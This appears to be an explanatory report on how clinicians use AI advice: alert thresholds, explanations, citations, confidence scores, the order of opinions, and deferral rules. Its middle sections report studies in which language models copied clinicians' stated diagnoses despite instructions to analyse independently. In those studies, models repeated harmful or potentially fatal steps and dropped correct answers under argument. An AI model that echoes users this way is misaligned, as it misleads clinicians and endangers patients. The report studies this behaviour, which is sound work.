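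Radiologists seem to become more accepting of AI advice with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half while others accepted nearly all. The fall could mean that radiologists had learned to trust a good tool or that they had stopped checking it, and agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

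### Fewer alerts, at the right time

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold at which the software gives an alert. The figures below are invented and continue the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are ill. They assume that staff can't tell true alerts from false ones, and that staff act on a larger share of alerts when a larger share of them are true.

| Threshold | Ill patients flagged | Ill patients missed | False alerts | True share of alerts | Alerts staff act on | Ill patients helped |
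|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% | 40% | 7.6 |
| Medium | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% | 60% | 10.8 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 29 | 34% | 90% | 13.5 |
| Very high | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 95% | 9.5 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches one more ill patient but adds 98 false alerts. That might be worthwhile for a deadly illness if staff always acted on the alerts. With the response rates in the table, however, the high threshold helps the most patients, even though it misses five. To choose a threshold, a hospital therefore has to measure what its staff do with the alerts as well as how accurate the software is.

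Hospitals can also cut alerts selectively. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission replaced its system with a more selective one, which reduced the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. A nursing-led programme described in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* reduced interruptions by systematically looking for alerts to retire or redesign. Neither result shows whether patients were safer.

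Tiered alerts, like those in AI Consult in Kenya, interrupt the clinician only for serious problems. Some hospitals also require a written reason before a clinician can override a severe alert, or use machine learning to hide alerts that a particular prescriber tends to ignore. These approaches have proved feasible at single sites, according to the review that reported on British nurses. Hiding ignored alerts looks risky, however. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 78% of kidney alerts and were usually wrong to do so. Software that learned from their behaviour would hide alerts they needed.

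Better timing may not need new technology. One clinician interviewed about alert fatigue wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much time tracking them. The prompt about home medicines could wait until the pharmacists have finished.

Feedback on ignored alerts would address the learning problem directly, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works. A hospital could show each doctor a sample of the alerts they dismissed and what happened to the patients. It would need to choose the sample carefully, because most patients do fine after a doctor ignores an alert, and a few random cases would mainly teach the doctor to keep ignoring alerts.

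## Do explanations, confidence scores and citations help clinicians judge the advice?

Fewer and better-timed alerts may get clinicians to read the advice, but they still have to decide whether to believe it. Developers have tried to help by showing something alongside the answer:

- A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output.
- Written reasons argue for the diagnosis in ordinary language.
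- A confidence score gives the probability that the answer is right.
- A record on similar cases shows how often the software was right about earlier patients who resembled this one.
- Linked sources let the clinician read the guideline or textbook passage behind an LLM's answer.

Explanations, confidence scores and citations can each make advice more convincing. This raises the adoption rate (how often clinicians switch to correct advice), but if wrong advice also becomes more convincing, the retention rate (how often they keep their own correct answer) falls. These additions help clinicians judge the advice only if they tend to look different when the AI is wrong.

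### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They got 73.0% of the diagnoses right on the first two cases, which they assessed without AI. On the next six, they saw an AI model's estimates, and about half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

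Three of those six cases came with estimates from an ordinary model and three with estimates from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows how much accuracy changed from 73.0%.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
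|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps' apparent benefit with the biased model could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Heat maps could therefore have undone more than half of the damage, but the trial gives no good evidence that they undid any. Most of the damage came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have.

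The biased model's heat maps highlighted bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, even though the evidence for pneumonia is in the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these maps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

But a heat map shows where the model found its evidence without naming that evidence. A clinician who saw a highlighted collarbone had to know what the colours meant, realise that a collarbone is no guide to pneumonia, and then discard the estimate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Those participants had little reason to look for such a problem. A line of text such as "this estimate depends mostly on the patient's age" might have worked better,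 though the trial didn't test one.

The participants weren't radiologists and answered an online survey, so specialists might do better with the same maps. But ordinary software errors may be harder to spot, because the heat map will look sensible if a model focuses on the right shadow and misreads it. This is awkward for regulators, because the FDA asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

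Heat maps also add little when the software is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

### Written reasons

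LLM output can include the evidence for a diagnosis, which removes one weakness of heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

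| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

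Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), so faults in the reasoning don't seem to have discouraged them from following a diagnosis.

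A simpler explanation is that the advice was more accurate. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the number of cases it got right from 15 to 16 out of 20. That five-point gain could account for much of the reasoning format's 7.2-point advantage over a diagnosis alone. The reasoning format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. But when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning format.

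The list of five diagnoses looks risky because radiologists usually followed its first choice even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete, so physicians stop looking for other diagnoses.

Experiments on other kinds of advice had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used abstract reasoning puzzles, people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw an LLM's explanation and 37.5% when they saw a stated probability, but neither display measurably improved overall accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost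 every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

### Linked sources

Citations should help clinicians judge advice better than an LLM's reasons do, because clinicians can check them against a source the LLM didn't write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from August. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and an LLM then answers from the retrieved passages. For the physicians' study they used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers.

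The 46 participants, all physicians in dermatology, came from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

With CORA's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The adoption rate was 64.3% and the retention rate 64.6%, almost the same as in the earlier worked example, and the outcome was similar. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, so physicians would have been more accurate if they had always copied it. CORA and the unaided physician were both wrong in 6.0% of decisions, about 1.6 times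 as often as if their errors were independent.

Physicians' opinions of the citations were strongly related to what they did next. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Switched away from own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
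| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When physicians perceived support for an answer, adoption was higher (76.9% versus 34.0%) and retention was lower (34.8% versus 92.0%). Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, and physicians were poor at telling which of the supported answers were wrong. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

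But it was reasonable for physicians to be swayed. When they saw support for CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of these 144 disagreements (84%), compared with 50 of 75 (67%) when they saw none. Switching because of a supportive passage gained them 93 right answers and lost them 15. Their caution about unsupported answers preserved 23 right answers but left 33 errors uncorrected.

The 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. Perceived support also wasn't randomised. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have read a passage generously and then switched because of that doubt. The lower retention might have appeared even without citations.

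No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show whether citations improved decisions. Some of the gain may also have come from physicians considering the question a second time. The physicians also had to rate every passage, which made them read the sources more carefully than a busy doctor might. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and would show some answers without passages.

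### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, if an AI gives 100 diagnoses a confidence of 80%, about 80 of them should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident, and a clinician who believes the score will trust the AI's diagnoses too much.

Calibrated confidence scores can help clinicians decide which answers to doubt only if the scores vary between cases. An AI that is right in 87% of cases could report 87% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated. Now suppose it reports 95% confidence in 80 cases out of 100 and 55% in the other 20, and both figures are calibrated. Its overall accuracy is still 87%. A clinician who is right in 75% of each group could follow the AI on the 80 cases and their own judgement on the 20, and would be right in 76 + 15 = 91 of the 100 cases, more than either would get right alone.

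This only works if clinicians do better than the AI on cases where the AI is unsure, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays for a severe form of lung failure, physicians were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low, and the AI was often more accurate when physicians were unsure.

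Qazi and colleagues tested confidence signals on physicians after their first trial had shown that doctors with AI training still followed planted errors. Their second trial, a preprint from June 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour for each recommendation.

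According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues chose each colour by averaging three LLMs' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above this but below 100%, and green meant all three models were 100% confident. For example, if the usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light.

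Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the comparison was randomised and half of the advice was wrong. The ratings didn't have to be calibrated to be useful, as long as red appeared more often beside wrong advice than right advice.

The benefit could well be smaller in a real clinic. The researchers planted the errors, and an LLM may detect a mistake inserted into its answer more easily than one it would make itself. GPT-5.1 was also rating recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the other two models may miss some of the same errors. If all three give bad advice a high confidence rating, the physician sees a green light next to it.

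Everyone in the intervention group saw both the overall accuracy and the coloured signals, so the trial can't separate their effects. We also can't tell from the 7.6 points whether physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both.

### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) did separate overall accuracy from information about the individual case, but its participants were 272 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, not clinicians. They guessed whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. One group had no AI, and the other four saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. Of those four, one saw only the predictions, one learned beforehand that the model was 80% accurate, one saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and one saw its accuracy for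 similar people alongside its overall accuracy.

The researchers produced that last figure by training a second, simpler model to predict when the first would be wrong. The second model grouped people by characteristics associated with the first model's mistakes, and participants saw how often the first model had been right for the relevant group. A hospital could similarly show, for example, that its X-ray software was right in only 62 of 100 earlier patients with a pacemaker.

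*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Gurney, Behzad and others, takes results from a 272-participant study with the same five-way comparison and applies them to physicians. It reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while stating its accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The 2025 paper reports that any information about the AI's performance improved results compared with no feedback, and that accuracy on similar cases was only slightly better than ordinary confidence scores.

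The later account makes sense for overall accuracy. Like the confidence score of the AI that is always "87% sure", this figure never changes, so it can't help identify a doubtful answer. But the result is not a measurement of physicians. Participants had about 15 minutes with an unfamiliar task and learned after every guess whether they were right, feedback that clinicians rarely get.

That feedback may explain why participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI. Gurney and colleagues infer that people learn when to trust a system through exposure to it rather than through explanations. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because their physicians saw every patient's outcome and still kept following meaningless AI labels. Feedback probably helps more when it shows directly that the AI was wrong, as in the income task, than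 when clinicians must infer the error from which patients recover.

Hospitals would also have to decide which cases count as similar. A narrow definition leaves too few earlier patients for a reliable percentage, and a broad one moves the percentage closer to overall accuracy.

### More confidence without better decisions

Clinicians may like a display that doesn't make them more accurate. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians more confident than ordinary AI support did, but no more accurate. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations increased trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

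AI advice can raise clinicians' confidence even without an explanation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who reread mammograms with AI changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%. Their confidence rose much more often than it fell, though rereading without AI might also have caused some of these changes. In the autism study by Leroy and colleagues, clinicians' confidence was not related to whether the software was right. Extra confidence can do harm even if the diagnosis stays the same, because a doctor who feels sure may not order the test that would reveal a mistake.

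Current evidence suggests that heat maps and a stated overall accuracy do little to improve decisions. Written reasons and citations can change what clinicians decide, but mainly by making them more willing to accept the advice. They are therefore most useful when the AI is usually right, and most dangerous in the cases it still gets wrong. Information about how reliable the AI is in the case at hand seems most likely to improve judgement, though the direct evidence from physicians comes from a single trial with deliberately inserted errors. Before paying for any of these displays, a hospital could give all its clinicians the same mixture of right and wrong advice, show the display to only half of them, and compare how often each group adopts right advice and how often it retains its own correct judgement when the advice is wrong.

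## Should the clinician or the AI give the first opinion?

The value of advice depends partly on when the clinician sees it. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before examining the evidence may anchor on it, and an LLM can anchor on an opinion the doctor has typed in.

There are four main ways to order the opinions:

| Arrangement | Steps | Who may anchor on what |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI answers, then the clinician reads its answer and decides | The clinician on the AI's answer |
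| Clinician first | The clinician records an answer, the AI gives its own, and the clinician keeps or revises theirs | The clinician on their own answer, and the AI on the clinician's if it can see it |
| Both independently | Each answers without seeing the other's view, then the clinician compares the two | The clinician on their own answer, during the comparison |
| AI as critic | The clinician records a plan and the AI only comments on it | The AI on the clinician's plan |

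### AI first against clinician first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases and marking scheme were the same as in the first GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues. The AI was GPT-4 with customised instructions to make its own analysis of the case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticise each diagnosis. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered using ordinary references, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them.

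Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave the second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. The abstract probably rounds the median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%, while the results section gives the mean. The AI's score comes from only 30 responses and wasn't significantly different from the scores of physicians who used the AI.

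The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (1.1% to 16%). This is some evidence for putting the AI first, but the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because this was one of several secondary comparisons and the test treated every case as independent although each physician answered about four.

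The trial also had no separate control group. The 75% is the average of the clinician-first group's answers before they consulted the AI, so some of their rise to 82% may come from looking at the case twice.

Consulting the AI sometimes made answers worse. In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. On a four-point scale, the improved answers gained 102 points in total and the worsened ones lost 13. The gains seem to outweigh the losses, but a lost point could be a harmless test or a dangerous omission, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

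### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The customised instructions told GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. While reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues noticed that it didn't seem to, so they checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group. In 48% of the clinician-first cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. To see how much overlap would occur anyway, they made the same comparison in the AI-first group, where the AI had never seen the physician's answers, and found complete overlap in 3% of cases.

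The sample came from only two of the six written cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the difference between 14 cases out of 29 and one out of 29 is hard to explain by chance.

The instruction probably failed because telling an LLM to ignore the physician's answer doesn't remove that answer from the text that shapes its output. Everett and colleagues also point to training in which human raters reward the responses they prefer. People often prefer agreement, so the model learns to agree.

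If an AI repeats the clinician's own opinion, the clinician may become more confident for no good reason. Suppose again that the clinician is right in 75% of cases and the AI in 87%, with independent errors, and, to be cautious, that they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. They then agree in 68.5% of cases, and 95% of the agreed answers are right. If the AI instead copies the clinician in a random half of cases, they agree in 84% of cases, but only 83% of the agreed answers are right. The AI also corrects only half as many of the clinician's errors as it would if it always answered independently.

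### Steering towards right and wrong answers

In a March 2026 preprint, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this effect in newer models. They used 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first answered from the case alone, then received the same case with a simulated clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version listed the correct diagnosis among several, while the misleading version left it out and recommended worse next steps.

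Expert reasoning raised the share of the models' answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points. The expert had already written down the correct diagnosis, so the models could gain by copying it, and these figures therefore don't show that clinicians' input does more good than harm. The results also varied a lot by model, with misleading reasoning lowering GPT-4o's share by 29.8 points and barely changing Gemini 3 Pro's.

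Clinicians also rated how much harm each bad recommendation could do, and the researchers then counted how often the models repeated it. The table gives averages over the 21 configurations.

| Worst harm the step could cause | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

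A model may recommend a harmful step without being steered towards it, so steering doesn't account for all of this. Gemini 3 Pro in its high-reasoning setting gave 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once. Seeing the clinician's plan barely increased its overlap with harmful steps, but greatly increased GPT-4o's.

The difference between the two columns suggests running the model many times as a safeguard and keeping only the recommendations that appear in more than half the runs. This filter also kept about 73% of the helpful steps the expert had proposed. A simpler measure is to add a sentence saying that the clinician isn't confident in their reasoning. GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of answers on its own and 65.1% after misleading input, and the added sentence reversed this drop. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially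 fatal steps. A hospital would also have to add the sentence automatically, because a clinician who is confidently wrong won't add it.

Arguing with the model isn't a reliable test of its answer either. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis after an argument for the right one, but it also switched from a right diagnosis in 97% of runs after an argument for a plausible wrong one. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing about the patient by persuading GPT-4o to change its answer. The versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave up a right answer at most 7.3% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction at most 27.5% of the time.

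### Hiding the clinician's view from the model

The AI can't copy an opinion it never receives. A system could keep the two opinions independent in three steps:

1. The clinician enters a diagnosis and plan, and the software locks them.
2. The software sends the model the facts of the case without the clinician's answer, and stores the model's response.
3. The clinician sees both answers side by side, with the differences marked, and makes the final decision.

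If a model writes the comparison in the third step, it should work in a new session and leave the stored answer unchanged. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians always record their judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and that a second clinician independently review cases where the first clinician and the AI disagree. This second review would be expensive if disagreements were common, so a hospital might reserve it for disagreements with serious consequences.

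It is hard to hide the clinician's view from the AI because the patient's record is full of it. A note may say "probable pneumonia, antibiotics started", and an order for a scan of the lung arteries shows that someone suspects a clot. Software can remove the assessment and plan from a note, but it can't recover the questions the doctor didn't think to ask. Hiding the clinician's view also means the model can't benefit from good clinical reasoning. This loss matters less than the 20.4-point gain suggests, because the clinician still has that reasoning when comparing the answers.

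In the trial by Everett and colleagues, neither group had the physicians and the AI assess the case independently of each other. Physicians in the AI-first group read the AI's answer before giving their own, while the AI in the clinician-first group received the physicians' answers before producing its own. A third group, in which the AI received only the case, would show how much the clinician-first arrangement lost because the AI copied the physicians.

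### Making clinicians commit or wait

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think before accepting advice. Other forms show the advice only on request or after a delay.

Some of these techniques work, but they have drawbacks. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments, mostly with non-experts, in which cognitive forcing reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance but took more time. Users also disliked it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the designs that best reduced over-reliance frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

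Fogliato and colleagues then tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output with the image, while others had to record provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely revised their answers and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful, but didn't take noticeably longer.

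So committing first seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is more accurate. If it raises the retention rate by 20 percentage points and lowers the adoption rate by 10, the pair's accuracy falls by about 0.2 points in the earlier example, where the AI is right in 87% of cases and the clinician in 75%. If those two figures are swapped, the pair's accuracy rises by about 3.4 points. Having the clinician answer first therefore suits a specialist with a mediocre tool much better than it suits a junior doctor with an excellent one.

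Other results are mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a benefit among trainee teachers, but this may not apply to doctors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The designs failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

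Forcing doctors to reflect also failed to improve accuracy in a study without AI. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) randomised doctors and students to answer ten written cases with or without SLOW, a checklist for considering whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The 76 participants analysed got an average of 2.8 cases right with the checklist and 3.1 without it. The researchers had hoped for about one extra correct case in ten, but the confidence interval for the difference (−0.94 to 0.45 cases) excludes that. However, about three-quarters of the people who started didn't finish properly, so the result may not hold for doctors who take the exercise seriously.

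In separate interviews, doctors liked the checklist and felt it made them more thoughtful. But in the trial it didn't measurably slow them down, and some may have clicked through the prompts. Training may not help much either. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which teaching medical students to use forcing strategies didn't reduce their errors, and another in which mental health professionals improved after training in cognitive errors. A screen that withholds the AI's answer until the doctor commits to one seems more promising than a general reminder to think again, because the doctor can't just click past the screen.

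Patients may prefer that the doctor goes first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations were wary of diagnostic AI unless the physician had assessed the case independently before consulting it.

### An AI that only criticises

Computer programs have critiqued physicians' management plans since at least 1983. Everett and colleagues cite two from that year, ATTENDING and a consultation program that Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted for this purpose. AI Consult in Kenya is a modern example.

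An AI critic doesn't give the clinician a finished answer to copy. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* offers indirect evidence that this matters. In an online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged information, without recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

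The experiment compared flags with recommendations but didn't test comments on a plan the clinician had already written. An AI critic has to read that plan, so it is at risk of the copying that Lopez and colleagues measured. If the doctor is treating the wrong disease, the critic may check the dose but miss the wrong diagnosis. One possible fix is to have a model work up the case without the plan first, then use its answer to write the criticism.

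### The intended order and the actual one

Clinicians don't always use the AI in the order its designers planned. Even with a facilitator present in the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 43 physicians in the clinician-first group departed from the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. In 10% of that group's cases, the AI also left out the comparison it had been instructed to give.

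AI can influence a doctor's decision even when the doctor gives the first opinion. In an online study from Türkiye, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency doctors read 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung). The doctors gave their own reading, then saw the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan. On the subtle cases, they first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. In 211 of those instances (62%), they said they would order a CT after the software marked the leak.

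That is a useful result for a second reader, but the study can't show what happens when the software is wrong, because the researchers included only images it had read correctly. Also, 30% of the paired survey responses contradicted each other. When Cırıl and colleagues excluded those pairs, the overall rise in CT orders shrank from 18.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

In the hospital that supplied the images, the software analyses each X-ray as it arrives and displays a coloured box on the same screen. Unless the doctors hide the box, they may well see it before they look at the lungs. The software would then give the first opinion, and the simulation's result wouldn't apply to that ward.

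Clinicians using chatbots often decide first and never ask for a second opinion. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians use an LLM on complex written cases based on real patients. In 86% of the encounters they used it to look something up, such as a dose or a guideline, and in 70% they skimmed the answer. One doctor worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud, including vancomycin, then asked only how to dose the drug in a patient with poor kidney function and ignored the alternatives the model offered.

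This can be a sensible way to use an LLM, but it gives the model little chance to catch a wrong diagnosis. When Rahdari and colleagues asked five of the clinicians to write a referral note to a specialist and use it as the prompt, the clinicians read the model's answer more critically and checked whether it had identified the main problem. The study was too small to show whether their decisions improved.

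Records from real visits are hard to interpret unless they show whether the clinician or the AI gave the first opinion. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see the AI's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits, and the AI's top suggestion in 60.9%. They may have agreed with the AI because it was right or because they anchored on its suggestions. A hospital could test this by hiding the list in a random sample of visits until the clinician has entered a diagnosis, and measuring how much the agreement falls.

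## Can the AI decide which cases a human needs to review?

In all four of those arrangements a clinician still looks at every case, which is a poor use of time when most cases are easy. European breast screening programmes, for example, usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99 in 100 women screened don't have cancer. Deferral reduces this work by letting the software decide some cases alone.

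### The deferral rule

The simplest approach is to pass on a case whenever the AI is unsure, but this ignores how well the human would do. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and clinicians get only 55% of such cases right, asking one takes time and makes the answer worse. A better rule compares the two. The system answers if

AI's chance of being right ≥ human's chance of being right − cost of asking,

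and otherwise it defers. Both chances are for the kind of case at hand. The cost is on the same scale, so a cost of 3 percentage points means that the hospital would accept up to three extra mistakes in 100 cases to spare its clinicians those 100 reviews. The cost is higher where clinicians are scarce. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

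Suppose software checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the penalty for asking a clinician is 3 percentage points. The system then defers only when clinicians' chance of being right is more than 3 points higher than the AI's. On a clear image, the AI has a 96% chance of being right and clinicians have a 97% chance. The gap is only 1 point, so the system answers. On another image, a pacemaker hides part of the lung, and the chances drop to 70% for the AI and 88% for clinicians. The gap is now 18 points, so the system defers.

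### Estimating the human's chance

To estimate how often clinicians are right, a hospital needs past cases with the AI's output, the decision a clinician made without seeing it, and the correct answer. The correct answer is often the hardest to get. A biopsy shows whether a woman recalled by the radiologists has cancer, but if they sent her home, the screening programme has to wait and see whether a cancer appears.

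Choosing whether the AI or a clinician should decide also requires enough cases of each kind. If clinicians got 17 of 20 pacemaker X-rays right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 64% to 95%. That range is too wide to show who should decide if the AI's accuracy is 70%.

The estimate also goes out of date. Suppose new staff are right on only 72% of pacemaker X-rays. The AI should now answer, because 70 is more than 72 − 3, but software that uses the old figure will keep deferring. The software can also keep answering cases it should defer because clinicians have become better at them. This mistake is harder to notice, because clinicians no longer decide those cases and nobody sees the improvement. A hospital can avoid this by sending a small random sample of cases to a clinician who can't see the AI's answer.

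Deferral may change how clinicians perform. A clinician who gets only the difficult cases sees disease more often than before and may become quicker to suspect it, so their accuracy on the old mix of cases may not predict their accuracy on the deferred ones.

### Two ways to learn when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one model to make the diagnosis and decide when to hand over:

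1. The developers collect cases with the correct answer and a clinician's own answer.
2. They give the model an extra output, so that a pneumonia model can choose "yes", "no" or "defer".
3. For each case, training pushes up the output for the correct answer. If the clinician was right, it pushes up "defer" as well.
4. In use, the system takes the highest output, and a human gets the case if that is "defer".

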